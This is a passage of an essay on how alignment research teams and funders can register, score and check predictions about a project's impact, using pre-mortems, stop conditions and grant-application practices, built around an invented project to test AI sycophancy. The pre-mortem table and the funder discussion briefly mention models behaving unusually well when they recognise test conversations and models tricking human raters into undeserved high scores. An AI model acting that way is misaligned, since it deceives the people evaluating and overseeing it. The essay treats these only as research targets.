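Transluce, an established organisation, is a useful comparison for the sycophancy team. Anthropic mentioned one of Transluce's tools in its published report on Claude 4. The tool still gave Transluce less than a one-in-three chance of two documented uses, even with full funding. The team's 30% isn't directly comparable, because it requires only one developer and allows private confirmation. But a new team with no contacts at any developer should wonder whether 30% is too high.

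### Strict and loose criteria

FutureSearch chose public documents as its evidence so that anyone could check the outcomes, but this excludes a lot of real use. In its rationale for Transluce, FutureSearch says many developers and government institutes already use the tools privately. For the prediction to come true, two of them must report this use by name in an official evaluation, but they usually credit the outside organisations that carry out tests and not the makers of the software. FutureSearch gives the research organisation Forethought only a 12% chance without a donation for a similar reason. Forethought's staff advise people at leading AI developers, but outside think tanks are rarely credited in official policies.

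Strict criteria can also exclude the outcome a project is meant to produce. AI Safety Camp brings newcomers into the field, partly in the hope that they will go on to work in it, but its criterion explicitly does not count hiring as adoption. FutureSearch left out some proposals, such as a community space and a show that raises awareness of AI risk, because its question didn't suit them. A funder who used only this kind of question would undervalue indirect routes, even if the forecasts were good.

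Dates have a similar effect. With enough money, GPAI Policy Lab would probably have working prototypes between late 2027 and mid-2028, which leaves other organisations only a few months to adopt them before the deadline. If a government adopted one in February 2029, the prediction would still be false. A deadline is necessary, but the team should base it on how long users take to act, not on when the grant ends.

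A failed prediction under a strict criterion may be weak evidence that nobody used the work. Suppose the sycophancy team has built a valid test, the 30% estimate of a developer running it is right, and a developer who runs it has a one-in-three chance of naming it in public. The chance of a public mention is then 10%. If no mention appears in two years, the chance that a developer ran the test falls only from 30% to about 22% (0.20 / 0.90).

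With a criterion as loose as "developers find the test useful", the team could count a polite email as success. The criterion given earlier is a compromise. Accepting written confirmation from a developer's staff covers some private use, but readers have to trust an email that the developer may not want published. The team could ask the outside judge to read the email and confirm its contents.

The team could also register a strict and a loose prediction for the same step, giving a 10% chance to a public mention of the test and a 30% chance to any confirmed use. If only the loose prediction comes true, a reviewer will know that someone used the test without publicly mentioning it. If the team had registered only the strict prediction, the project would look like a failure.

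Strict criteria may also influence what a team does, since a team can lobby for the public mention it needs. FutureSearch expects a donation to help Transluce mainly by paying for work on disclosure standards, under which private use would be publicly documented. Such standards may be valuable in themselves, but a team that lobbies only to meet its criterion has less time to improve its test.

### Letting an expert decide

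Another way to score a vaguely worded prediction is to name a judge. Open Philanthropy's staff did this when they gave a 75% chance that an expert they trusted would consider a grantee's work "very good" after two years. According to Muehlhauser, a human judge can make almost any imprecise forecast checkable, though often at prohibitive cost.

The verdict may depend heavily on who judges. The safety researchers who compared proposals for Baig and colleagues at first agreed barely more often than chance, and recordings of their discussions show why. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, which discussion can correct, and in 9% one didn't know of relevant earlier work. In 23% they had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations or how future AI systems would behave, and discussion can't settle the latter. In another 21%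 they gave different weights to importance, novelty and ease.

These researchers had 90 minutes to rate 15 proposals alone, or six minutes each, before they discussed them in pairs. Judges of a finished project would have more time and would know what had happened, so they might well agree more often. Agreement rose to 83% in the few comparisons where a researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two proposals for the same question at least two points apart on a five-point scale. It is therefore safer to predict that two judges will both give a project at least four out of five after conferring than to predict that a single judge will find it slightly better than average.

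AI models would be cheaper judges, but so far they do badly at this task. The best model that Baig and colleagues tested, Fable 5, chose the proposal that the experts preferred in 60% of 92 pairs, against an estimated 77% for human researchers. All the others scored within the range of chance, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. Reversing the order of the two proposals shifted some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, and Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 reached 69% on pairs from different questions.

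*TastyBench* (2025), another test of models' research judgement, replaces experts' opinions with the rate at which papers gain citations. This has the advantage of measuring something that happens after the work is finished. However, like FutureSearch's criteria, it misses developers who quietly run a test before a release, because they don't cite anything.

### Prediction markets on research agendas

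In a prediction market, people trade shares that pay out if an event happens, so the price is a running estimate of the event's probability. The alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed markets on whole research agendas. A few people would write questions, such as how highly they would rank an agenda's importance in three years, open a market on each one, and promise to settle it with their own best answer when the time came.

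Wentworth thought the ideal person would be fairly new to the field and expect to spend the next few years in it. This person has to decide now which agendas to study, but will understand them much better later. The market would provide an early estimate of the person's later opinion of those agendas.

One reader took up the idea and opened markets on whether they would consider particular approaches important in four years. The draft listed four approaches, including Wentworth's agenda, natural abstractions. To settle a market, the reader planned to look for important results since the market opened and, unless the answer was obvious, probably consult respected researchers. The reader named two such researchers, including Wentworth, who might therefore have advised on the value of natural abstractions.

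Traders in such a market are predicting one person's opinion, which may change for reasons unrelated to the research. Someone who has spent four years on an agenda may be reluctant to call it unimportant, and may have chosen it because its price was high at the start. Wentworth also suggested narrower questions, such as how useful an agenda had been to later work over the four years. These are closer to the indirect routes in a registered statement, and a team could give them a stricter criterion, such as published results from a group that shares no author with the original one.

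A market could also give a single project an outside estimate before it begins. If traders put the chance that a developer runs the sycophancy test at 10%, the team would have to lower its own estimate of 30% or explain what it knows that the traders don't. This works only if enough well-informed people trade. A small project may attract only three or four traders, and the developer's own staff, who know most about whether it will run the test, may not be free to trade on that knowledge.

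## Running a pre-mortem

The sycophancy team has put a date and a probability on each step of its route, but it hasn't yet asked what could make a step fail. One way to ask is to run a *pre-mortem*. Before the project starts, the team imagines that the project has already failed and explains why. The psychologist Gary Klein devised the exercise more than 30 years ago because people who doubt a plan tend to keep quiet.

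Klein demonstrated this at a masterclass in 2022. McDermott (2023), who attended, recalls that Klein let the audience read the workshop's agenda and then asked for questions or comments, but nobody spoke. When Klein asked who had silently questioned the agenda, hands shot up. McDermott had noticed oddities in the order of events but assumed Klein had a reason for them.

### The procedure

Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, described the method for business readers. *The Pre-Mortem*, a handout from the US National Weather Service (NWS), adds timings from an earlier book of Klein's and allows about an hour for the whole exercise. Together they give these steps:

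1. The project team meets, and the leader makes sure that everyone knows the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed completely and embarrassingly. In the handout, the leader sees this in a crystal ball that is too cheap to show the cause.
3. Each person spends about three minutes alone, writing down every reason they can think of, especially those that would be impolitic in an ordinary meeting.
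4. Starting with the project manager, each person reads out one reason that nobody has given yet. Someone records it where all can see, and they keep going round until the lists run out.
5. The team changes the plan to deal with the two or three most worrying reasons and arranges another meeting about the rest.
6. Every three or four months, the team rereads the list and looks for signs of these problems.

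McDermott advises asking for answers more specific than "budget" or "time", then giving people another two minutes to write down what they could personally do to prevent the failure.

According to the NWS handout, Klein objects that people who draw up an ordinary list of risks still assume the plan will work, and so overlook some of its flaws. In a pre-mortem, the leader declares that the project has failed, so nobody has to argue that failure is likely, and finding a flaw becomes a way to look clever. The handout also contrasts the method with a "red team" of outsiders who attack the plan. Outsiders are expensive, so red teams seldom meet repeatedly.

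Both cases Klein describes at length concern whether anyone could use the work. One team was building software for military planners of air campaigns. In the pre-mortem, a member who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting pointed out that one algorithm would take hours to run on some of the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. In the other case, the team imagined that its research project had failed because nobody had left time to prepare a business case before the company's next review of new products.

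### What the experiments measured

In a 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, people who treated an event as certain gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who treated it as merely possible. Klein cites the experiment as showing that people get 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for an outcome if they imagine it has already happened. Collins points out in *The premortem* that the result is weaker than that, because the researchers did not assess whether the reasons were any good. *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow*, a study in a health centre, also reports the 30% as a gain in accuracy.

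Other experiments measured confidence. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, had 178 students assess a lockdown plan for H1N1 flu in one of five ways. By Collins's account, a pre-mortem lowered confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing its pros and cons or its cons alone. Once the students had thought of solutions, confidence recovered most in the pre-mortem group. In an experiment with only 53 students, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, also found that confidence fell more among those who imagined failure than among those who imagined success or did an unrelated task. In their second experiment, with 43 students, doing the exercise alone or in a group made no detectable difference.

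Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were already too confident, and these experiments did not test the plans against real outcomes. If the sycophancy team lowers its probability that a developer will run the test from 30% to 15% after a pre-mortem, the new forecast may be less accurate. The team could register both forecasts with little effort. A funder that collected such pairs from many projects could compare the Brier scores from before and after the pre-mortems to find out whether the exercise makes forecasts more accurate.

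The evidence on the quality of the reasons is stronger. Gallop's *How to Catch a Black Swan* compared pre-mortems with brainstorming. According to Collins, 101 experienced managers and engineers worked in teams of four to six, and each team had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact. A panel of experts judged the results blind. The pre-mortem teams found more risks that the panel considered creative and plausible, and they suggested more effective changes to the plan. They were also better at spotting the serious risks that people had missed in the real project behind the scenario, which is the closest any of these studies came to checking whether the reasons were right.

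Only one of the experiments measured how well a team carried out its plan. In *Premortem light* (2016), 48 officer cadets tackled six unfamiliar field challenges in small teams, using a short pre-mortem for half the challenges and their usual method for the rest. They made fewer errors with the pre-mortem and took no longer overall. But field challenges are short and carried out by the people who plan them, so the result may not apply to a year of research that depends on people outside the team adopting its product.

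The evidence from longer projects is mostly counts of the risks people identified. The ten teams in *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (2023) listed an average of 17.8 reasons for failure near the start of a year-long project, but all ten did the exercise, so there was no comparison group. A task team at EFCOG, an association of US Department of Energy contractors, reviewed almost eight years of use and reported that about half a day's work identified up to 60 risks. None of these studies compared research projects that began with a pre-mortem to similar ones that didn't.

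A pre-mortem may also encourage excuses. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports four studies with 2,345 people who were predicting sports results, pursuing health goals or solving anagrams. Imagining failure lowered their confidence but also made them more likely to blame causes outside their control, such as luck or the weather. It didn't make them more likely to do anything to improve their results. The participants were individuals, and a colleague might have challenged such excuses. Still, an alignment team would find "developers weren't interested" a comfortable explanation. The leader should ask what about the test, or the way the team presented it, left developers uninterested.

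### Manifund's failure question

Manifund, a website where charitable projects seek funding, asks applicants a similar question: "What are the most likely causes and outcomes if this project fails?" Applicants answer in public while asking for money, and the word "if" leaves open whether the project will fail. Their answers are therefore closer to an ordinary list of risks than to a pre-mortem.

Forethought, which studies how the world should handle the arrival of superintelligent AI, gave four possible causes of failure. It might make mistakes in its research or choose the wrong priorities, have good ideas that nobody acts on, fail to attract and keep the best people, or be too slow if very advanced AI arrives extremely soon. The answer covers failures of both research (the first cause) and the route to impact (the second). But it has no dates or thresholds, so a reader in 2028 would struggle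 to tell whether Forethought had chosen the wrong priorities. Elsewhere in the application, Forethought expects to hire at least three researchers, and adding a deadline to that would easily make the cause about staff checkable.

The historian Johan Fredrikzon asked for $5,000 to spend a month writing a grant proposal for a two- to three-year history of the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. Fredrikzon answered that without this month there would be no proposal, and so no money for the larger project, and that if funders turned the proposal down, Fredrikzon would revise and resubmit it or look for other partners. This answer is easier to check, since the proposal will either exist or not and the application names several of the intended funders. However, it gives no reason why a funder might reject the proposal. It is also easy to check partly because it covers little of the route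 to impact. Even if a funder accepts the proposal, nobody will know for years whether the history affects how people deal with AI.

Neither answer names an observation that would lead the applicant to stop.

### Two pre-mortems for the sycophancy project

The invented sycophancy team estimates a 30% chance that it will fail to build a valid test. Its estimates also imply a 49% chance that it builds one but no developer runs it (0.7 × 0.7), and a 15% chance that a developer runs the test but doesn't use the result to change its training (0.7 × 0.3 × 0.7). The route is therefore about twice as likely to fail as the research. But researchers know far more about research than about the route, and would probably spend most of a single session on the research.

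One remedy is to hold two sessions. Bettin, Steelman and colleagues describe doing this in *Identifying and Addressing Risks in the Early Design of a Sociotechnical System*, when they were designing a device that libraries would lend out to connect people with little computer experience to a human tutor. Their team of six held one session about using the device and another about borrowing and returning it. In an hour and a half they came up with 30 reasons for failure and 33 solutions, 15 of which none of them had considered before. One reason was that nobody would use the device because nobody had heard of it. In the second session, they realised that the lenders they had worked with were all enthusiasts, and that they needed to design for librarians who were not.

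The sycophancy team's leader could open the first session by announcing that it is month 12 and the test is worthless. In the second session, it is month 30, the test is valid, and it has changed nothing. The team should invite someone who has worked on a developer's testing staff to the second session, since its own members can only guess how such people make decisions. The invented results might include these:

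| What failed | Reason | Change to the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Human raters could not agree on whether a model was flattering the user or had been persuaded by a good argument | Try out the rating instructions before building anything else |
| Research | Models recognised the conversations as artificial and behaved unusually well | Start from real conversations that users have agreed to share |
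| Route | The developers already had private tests that seemed good enough | Ask what those tests miss and aim at the gap |
| Route | The test's only supporter at a developer changed jobs | Find contacts at several developers |
| Route | The result arrived a week before release, too late for retraining | Make the test work on half-trained models |

If a small team wants to get the reasons from an AI model instead, one study suggests that it would do better to have the model write many separate forecasts of whether a developer will run the test, and look at where they differ, than to ask it for one list. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) asked language models to name in advance the questions that their forecasts of basketball games and world events would depend on, then compared these with the questions on which the models' separately written forecasts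 actually disagreed. The two sets overlapped less than they would have by chance. Many of the models were small, and the study did not test whether either set contained the real causes of the outcomes.

### Stop conditions

Klein's procedure ends with a stronger plan, which may not be enough if the project shouldn't continue. *The Premortem* (Adam Smith, Esq., 2017) quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who thought the exercise took little effort and was very worthwhile, but guessed that a team about to adopt a plan would generally adjust it rather than abandon it. A registered statement should therefore turn the most serious reasons for failure into *stop conditions*, which are observations, named in advance, that will lead the team to end or redirect the project.

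Project managers already do something similar with smaller problems. Mountain Goat Software's *Use a Pre-Mortem to Identify Project Risks Before They Occur* recommends attaching a trigger and a response to each major risk. For example, if the hardware isn't available by 18 September, someone comes in over the weekend to set it up. A stop condition also pairs a trigger with a response, but the response is to give up part or all of the plan.

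The sycophancy team could base its stop condition for the research on rater agreement. By the end of month 4, two trained raters will separately judge whether the model gave in to the user in each of 200 trial conversations. If they agree on fewer than 70%, the team will stop building the test and publish what it has learned about why the raters disagree.

The threshold follows from the team's requirement that a valid test agree with human raters on at least 80% of conversations. When two raters give opposite answers, the test can match only one of them. If they agree on 70% of conversations, even a perfect test will match the average rater on at most 85% (0.70 + 0.30/2), which leaves little room for error. If they agree on less than 60%, no test can reach 80%.

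The condition for the route could be that someone on the testing staff of one of the five named developers has tried a draft of the test by the end of month 8. If nobody has, the team will drop the direct route and spend the remaining four months making the test easy for other research groups to use.

A good stop condition is much more likely to be met in a project that is going to fail than in one that is going to succeed. Suppose that if a developer will eventually run the test, there is an 80% chance that someone has tried a draft by month 8, and that otherwise the chance is 20%. If nobody has tried one, the probability that a developer will run the finished test falls from 30% to about 10%:

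(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 0.10

The direct route's overall chance then falls from 6% to 2%. But the team would learn almost nothing if no developer had publicly mentioned the test by month 8, because the test isn't due for release until month 12.

On these figures, the team would also give up on the direct route in a fifth of the cases where a developer would have run the test. This risk is a reason to redirect the project rather than end it, especially as the indirect route may be unaffected. The team could also use the risk to justify ignoring the condition once it is met, so a named outsider should decide whether it has been met. If the team changes the deadline, it should record the change and the reason in a dated amendment.

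### How much of the list to register

People may be less frank in a pre-mortem if they know that a funder will read the results. In *Conducting a Pre-Mortem*, Miller and Rosenblum (2017) recommend the exercise for US national security plans. They have used it many times on such plans but kept no written record, because they feared that a plan's opponents inside the government would use the list of problems against it, or that the list would leak to the press or Congress.

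An alignment team has similar reasons to worry if it is competing for money with teams that do not disclose how their projects might fail. It could keep the discussion private and register only the stop conditions and the few reasons behind them. But if the project later fails for another reason, a reviewer will not know whether anyone predicted it. To reduce this problem, the team could keep a dated copy of the full list of possible failures and show it to the reviewer at the end.

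Miller and Rosenblum also warn that participants may weaken a plan by trying to remove every risk, and that a plan with very little risk may have little upside. The sycophancy team could make its direct route more likely to succeed by testing only for flattery about poems, but it would lose the more important test on flawed safety plans.

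## What funders ask for in advance and what they check afterwards

Many alignment teams first write down their route to impact in a grant application. Like a registered statement, an application has a date, and someone outside the team keeps a copy. Its value as a record depends on what the funder asks, who can read the answer, and whether anyone rereads it after the work ends.

### What the forms ask

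The UK government's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, an international fund for alignment research, in July 2025. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five criteria for first-stage applications. One is that a proposal should be "actionable", which includes outlining "pathways for impact", such as how the findings will reach the people who need them or be applied in practice. Applicants have no separate space for this at the first stage, only 500 words for the problem and their solution, 500 for deliverables and a timeline, and 200 for the budget. Shortlisted teams then spend four weeks developing a full proposal with an adviser from the institute, and an independent panel assesses it.

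Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) for technical AI safety research limited first-stage applications to 300 words. The funder supplied much of the route to impact itself by listing 21 research areas and explaining its two motivations, which were to keep AI agents of roughly human ability under control and to find safety techniques that would still work on far more capable systems. It told applicants that it might ask them to connect their proposals to these motivations.

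The same funder, now called Coefficient Giving, listed theory of change first among the criteria in its *Request for Proposals* for AI governance. Its staff considered whether a project had a plausible strategy for making a global catastrophe less likely or less severe, and whether that strategy justified the proposed activities. They also wanted applicants to identify the most important ways the project could fail or do harm, rather than list every possible risk.

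The AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund) is less strict about theories of change. In *Our grantmaking process*, its managers say they are most excited by a clear one but will fund a project with a vaguer or less direct case if they think it is good enough. One manager investigates each application and scores it from −5 to +5. Other managers can then read the assessment and add their own scores. The fund approves the grant if the average passes a threshold, probably between 2.5 and 3.

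AI Safety Camp, which organises teams of newcomers around short research projects, suggests the most probing questions. In its template for project leaders, it invites them to explain how success would reduce risk from advanced AI and what they assume about how AI and society work. The template also has prompts for a backup plan, the most and least ambitious versions of the project, and how the project could make the world worse. However, the questions about the route to impact are only suggestions for people who are unsure what to write.

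At the other extreme, Thinking Machines Lab's *Safety Research Grants* requires only a one-page summary of the research and details of the people involved. The company, which develops AI models, judges relevance, feasibility, whether a proposed test measures what it is meant to measure, and how easily others could use the method. Checking what a test measures suits the first step of the invented sycophancy project, building a valid test. Ease of use bears on whether anyone will adopt the test, but applicants don't have to name a user.

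The Long-Term Future Fund, for years a main source of small grants in this field, announced its closure in 2026. Its host, EA Funds, has replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund, which has a new team and mostly makes early-stage grants below $150,000.

The table compares these programmes. "Not stated" means that the funder's published description doesn't cover the point.

| Programme | What applicants say about impact | Length | Is the answer public? | Later check |
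|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, Alignment Project | Pathways for impact, under one of five criteria | No separate space at the first stage | Not stated | Final report against agreed outcomes |
| Open Philanthropy, technical call | How the project fits the funder's motivations, if staff ask | 300 words for the whole first stage | Not stated | Not stated |
| Coefficient Giving, governance call | Theory of change and main risks | Up to an hour for the first form, 2 to 6 hours for the second | Not stated | Evidence of success, when considering renewal |
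| ARM Fund | Theory of change, preferably a clear one | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| AI Safety Camp | Theory of change, assumptions, backup plan, possible harms | Summary of 50 to 200 words, the rest open | Yes, if the camp accepts the project | Not stated |
| EA Funds, Transformative AI Fund | Not stated | Not stated | A public list of most grants, with write-ups of some | Quarterly reports on the fund's grants |
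| Thinking Machines Lab | Relevance to important safety problems | One page for the whole project | Not stated | Check-ins during the project |

Several of these programmes are no longer open. The UK AI Security Institute reports on its page for *The Alignment Project* that it awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in the first round and doesn't expect to run a similar programme in 2026. Open Philanthropy's technical call closed in April 2025 and its governance call in January 2026. Open Philanthropy has since moved staff towards its own search for gaps in the field, and through *Project Tailwind* it now looks for founders to launch ambitious safety initiatives. Thinking Machines Lab's call, which offered up to $50,000 in computing credits, closed in September 2026.

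None of these funders requires a probability for each step of the route, or a rule for deciding whether the step happened. An applicant could volunteer both, but 300 words leave little room. The sycophancy team would need about 60 words just to state the rule for one step, that a named developer runs the team's test by month 24.

The institute comes closest to asking what would happen without the project. According to its *Grants* page, applicants to its Challenge Fund, a separate programme with grants of up to £200,000, should show "clear pathways to impact" and propose research that would not occur without the money. This question is narrower than the one in the sycophancy team's statement, because another group might still release a similar test even if the team could not start without a grant.

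### An application is written to persuade

Suppose the sycophancy team believes there is a 30% chance that a developer will run its test, but writes 50% in its application. The direct route's chance of success then appears to be 10.5% instead of 6.3%. The exaggeration may win the team the grant. It would also worsen the team's expected Brier score by 0.04 (0.2²), but the team faces that penalty only if someone later scores the prediction.

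Funded applications would look too optimistic even if every applicant were honest. Suppose ten teams each have a 30% chance of getting a developer to run their test, but five estimate the chance at 20% and five at 40%. A funder that picks the five applications with the higher estimates will expect two successes and, on average, get one and a half. Comparing applications with results would show overconfidence, but part of it would come from how the funder chose. To separate that part from the applicants' own errors, the funder would have to follow up some of the teams it rejected.

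Applicants also adapt to what the funder believes. Open Philanthropy's list of research areas included AI models that trick human raters into giving them undeserved high scores. The sycophancy team could present its project under that heading and borrow the funder's explanation of why the problem matters. This saves time, and the explanation may be right, but a reviewer later reading the application will learn less about the team's own judgement.

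Advice from funders has a similar effect. A good adviser at the UK institute might spot an obstacle the team had missed, which would improve the project and its forecast. The final proposal would then partly reflect the adviser's judgement. If the team kept its first-stage application and the final version, a reviewer could see what had changed in those four weeks.

### Most applications stay private

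AI Safety Camp is the only one of these funders that promises to publish the plan. It posts the final version online when it accepts a project, so that people can decide whether to join the team. Project leaders therefore have a different reason to be persuasive, which is to attract collaborators, but anyone can reread the plan later. Leaders can revise the plan until it is posted, and it still serves as an advance record as long as the work has not begun.

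EA Funds plans to publish its own account of selected grants and why it made them. This is more useful for judging the funder than the team, since an applicant may have predicted one benefit and the funder may have paid for another. Grants that both sides agree to keep private will appear only in the fund's overall figures. Some work needs privacy, for instance when publishing a plan would reveal a dangerous weakness in an AI system.

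A private application can still serve as a record if the funder keeps it and later lets a reviewer read it, but funders sometimes close. The Long-Term Future Fund had made more than 820 grants worth almost $35 million since 2017. *Closing the LTFF* says the fund's departing managers want to retire the name because its track record mostly reflects the judgement of particular people. They transferred almost all of the open applications, where they had permission, to Lightcone Commons, a platform on which several funders share the work of evaluating proposals. Funders can still consider those applications, but the transfer doesn't make anyone responsible for checking the results of older grants.

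The managers' reason for retiring the fund's name also applies to predictions. A forecast about a grant should carry the name of the person who made it, because a future employer or donor would want to know how accurate that person's forecasts are. If it carries only the fund's name, a new team could inherit a reputation for good judgement that it didn't earn.

### Checking what the team delivered

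The UK AI Security Institute has the most developed checks of any funder in the table. It pays teams monthly in arrears, once they have reported on their milestones, and reviews the final report to see whether the team has met all the agreed outcomes. Teams may also have to submit an impact assessment, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). If a team can't complete its project and has no good reason, the institute may stop the funding or ask for some of the money back.

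Even so, a final report in month 12 could show only whether the first step of the sycophancy team's direct route had succeeded, because the other two steps aren't due until months 24 and 30. By the team's own estimates, there is a 64% chance (0.7 × 0.91) that it delivers a valid test but the direct route then fails. In that case, the project would look like a success when the grant ended.

The institute accepts deliverables such as papers, code, experiments and prototypes, which the team can produce without anyone else's cooperation. Tying payments to these makes sense because a funder spending public money has to know that the work took place, and it would be unfair to demand a refund when a developer's managers decided not to delay a release. A team that risked losing money this way would also stop naming developers in its statement and promise only what it controlled.

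So a funder needs two lists. The first would contain the deliverables on which payment depends. The second would contain dated predictions about who will use them. Those dates may fall well after the last payment, and the team would lose no money if a prediction failed. The institute could add the second list to its final report template, then send the team a short questionnaire in months 24 and 30.

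Funders who accept a high rate of failure need the second list even more. The ARM Fund and the Transformative AI Fund both expect a few big successes to make up for many grants that achieve little. That is a sensible way to fund speculative work, but it means that one failed grant is almost no evidence about a funder's judgement, and neither is one success that the funder picks out afterwards. The ARM Fund cites its managers' support for Robert Miles, who makes videos explaining AI safety. They were the first to fund the videos, through the Long-Term Future Fund, when others doubted the value of such public communication. They say they made the grant partly to learn whether the videos could have an impact, and they now consider it one of their better grants. A dated prediction of how many people the videos would reach would make this stronger evidence of foresight, especially alongside the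 predictions for grants that went badly.

Funders themselves are starting to face outside evaluation. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* reports that EA Funds has agreed to an evaluation of the Transformative AI Fund, planned for early 2027. By then the fund will have a record of decisions, but many of the projects it funds will be only a few months old, so the evaluators will be able to judge how it chooses grants but not yet most of the grants' effects.

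### Britain's experiment with compulsory impact statements

Britain's research councils, the public bodies that award most academic research grants there, ran a much larger experiment in asking applicants about impact. A 2006 report by a group under Peter Warry had urged them to increase the economic impact of the research they funded. In 2009 they began requiring grant applications to include an impact plan, soon renamed Pathways to Impact. Applicants typically had two pages to explain who might benefit from their research and how they would help that happen. They also wrote a shorter summary of the expected benefits.

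The councils told applicants they did not think researchers could predict the eventual effects of their work. They wanted researchers to think about possible users early, while there was still time to talk to them, and let applicants include the cost in their budgets. A historian could ask for money to work with a museum, for example, or an engineer for money to run workshops with manufacturers. The councils also promised not to disadvantage excellent research that had no obvious use. Researchers who expected no impact outside universities could use the space to explain why.

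The best argument for requiring researchers to plan for impact is that planning can make impact more likely. If the sycophancy team had to plan for impact, it might budget for two weeks of an engineer's time to get its test working on a developer's systems. That would make the route more likely to succeed, even if the team's estimate of 30% was badly wrong. Another argument is accountability. Taxpayers provide the money, so it seems reasonable for them to expect some account of how they might benefit.

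The councils later required an acceptable statement before a researcher could start work on a grant. Everyone therefore wrote one, including people who had nothing to say in it that they believed.

For *Artifice or Integrity in the Marketization of Research Impact?* (2017), Jennifer Chubb and Richard Watermeyer interviewed 50 academics at two research-intensive universities, one in Britain and one in Australia, where funders had introduced similar questions. Many interviewees talked about exaggerating the likely impact of their work, and some described the statements as little more than invention. They saw this as part of competing for grants, because a researcher who gave a modest and honest account risked losing to a rival who promised more, and careers depended on winning. Chubb and Watermeyer concluded that the pressure to sell research was damaging academics' integrity, and called the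 result "impact sensationalism".

Fifty interviews at two universities can't show how common exaggeration was in either country. People may overstate their cynicism about a form they resent. Chubb and Watermeyer also did not compare the statements with what the research went on to achieve. But the interviewees admitted something that reflected badly on them, which makes their accounts more credible. Their explanation is also hard to dismiss, because applicants gained from a more impressive statement and had little to fear if the impact never came.

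The councils required researchers to report publications, influence on policy, new companies and other outcomes through an online system called Researchfish for several years after a grant ended. This was far longer than most funders keep in touch, and the reports could have provided a good test of the original statements. However, the system was organised by type of outcome, so researchers listed whatever had happened rather than marking each route in their application as a success or a failure. A project could therefore report a respectable list of outcomes even if it had achieved none of the benefits it planned.

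UK Research and Innovation, which had taken over from the separate councils' joint body, dropped both the Pathways to Impact plan and the summary from applications from 1 March 2020. It said that impact had become a normal consideration in designing research, so applicants could discuss it in the main part of their case, and that removing the separate documents would reduce bureaucracy. It did not present the change as a retreat from impact, and its main reasons did not include the exaggeration that Chubb and Watermeyer described. The removal is therefore not an official finding that the statements had failed. Nobody showed that they had worked either, because there was no comparison group of similar projects without a statement.

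### What AI researchers wrote when a conference required it

AI researchers briefly faced a similar requirement in 2020, when every paper submitted to NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, had to discuss its broader impact, including possible harms to society. Unlike a route to impact, these statements had to cover bad effects as well as good ones, and they were about work that was already finished. Most of the researchers had never had to write about the consequences of their research before, so the statements show what people produce when such a requirement is new.

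*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) sorted the contents of a sample of 300 broader impact statements by theme. The themes included concerns about bias, privacy, jobs and the environment. The statements varied in how specific they were and how much uncertainty they expressed. Some described effects on particular groups of people, while others mainly described benefits to other researchers, such as a faster algorithm.

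In *AI Ethics Statements* (2022), Ashurst, Hine and colleagues collected the statements from all of the conference's 2020 papers and measured, among other things, how far researchers engaged with the task and how willing they were to discuss harms alongside benefits. Both varied with the paper's subject and with where its authors worked. The team concluded that a requirement needs the right incentives, clear guidance about what is expected, and some open discussion of the answers. Researchers in 2020 had little of any of these. A weak statement was not in itself a reason to reject a paper, and researchers had few earlier examples to learn from.

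A year earlier, some of the same researchers had defended the idea in *Institutionalizing Ethics in AI Through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021). They argued that a requirement could get researchers into the habit of anticipating consequences and help a field notice problems that no single team would deal with. They also warned that it could reduce a serious question to a formality. The same requirement could have both effects, because researchers can comply either by thinking hard about the question or by pasting in a paragraph.

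In 2021, after one year, NeurIPS replaced the compulsory section with a checklist on which authors report whether they have discussed possible negative effects. A checklist takes less time and makes omissions easy to spot, but a tick reveals even less about what a researcher expected than a vague paragraph does. The studies of the 2020 statements analysed only what people had written, so they can't show whether any of the predicted benefits or harms occurred.

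### Asking after the decision

Applicants to the British councils had a reason to exaggerate in their statements because a grant depended on them, while NeurIPS authors had little reason to make an effort because very little depended on theirs. A funder that wants honest predictions needs to make researchers care about accuracy without rewarding optimism.

A funder could ask for the probabilities after awarding the grant but before the work starts. The application would still describe the route, because the funder needs it to choose between projects. Once the decision was final, the team would give a probability and a date for each step. This would fit the Alignment Project's timetable, in which successful teams have two weeks to sign the funding agreement and ideally hold their first project meeting within two weeks after that. The sycophancy team could make its four estimates in an afternoon.

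Open Philanthropy's staff already made internal forecasts about grants they recommended. If grantees also made forecasts, comparing the two sets would show which side understood the projects better. But a team that hoped for another grant would be tempted to sound confident. The funder could reduce that temptation by telling teams in advance that a 10% estimate for something that never happened will count in their favour when it considers a renewal.

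## Choosing where to lodge the statement

A funder that collects predictions after awarding a grant will hold a dated copy of them, but outsiders may never see it. The sycophancy team could also keep its registered statement in a private file, post it online, enter it in a public registry or send it to a journal. Or it could publish a *hash*, a kind of digital fingerprint of the statement, and keep the text secret.

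| Where the statement goes | What this proves about the date | Who can read it | How the team could still mislead readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private file | Nothing to outsiders | The team | Edit or delete it |
| Trusted third party, such as a funder | As much as readers trust the third party | The third party | Quote only the parts that came true, unless the third party objects |
| Hash with a public timestamp | The text existed by that date | Nobody until the team reveals it | Never reveal it, or lodge several and reveal the best |
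| Public post | The date shown by the website, more reliably if an archive has a copy | Everyone | Edit or delete the post before anyone copies it |
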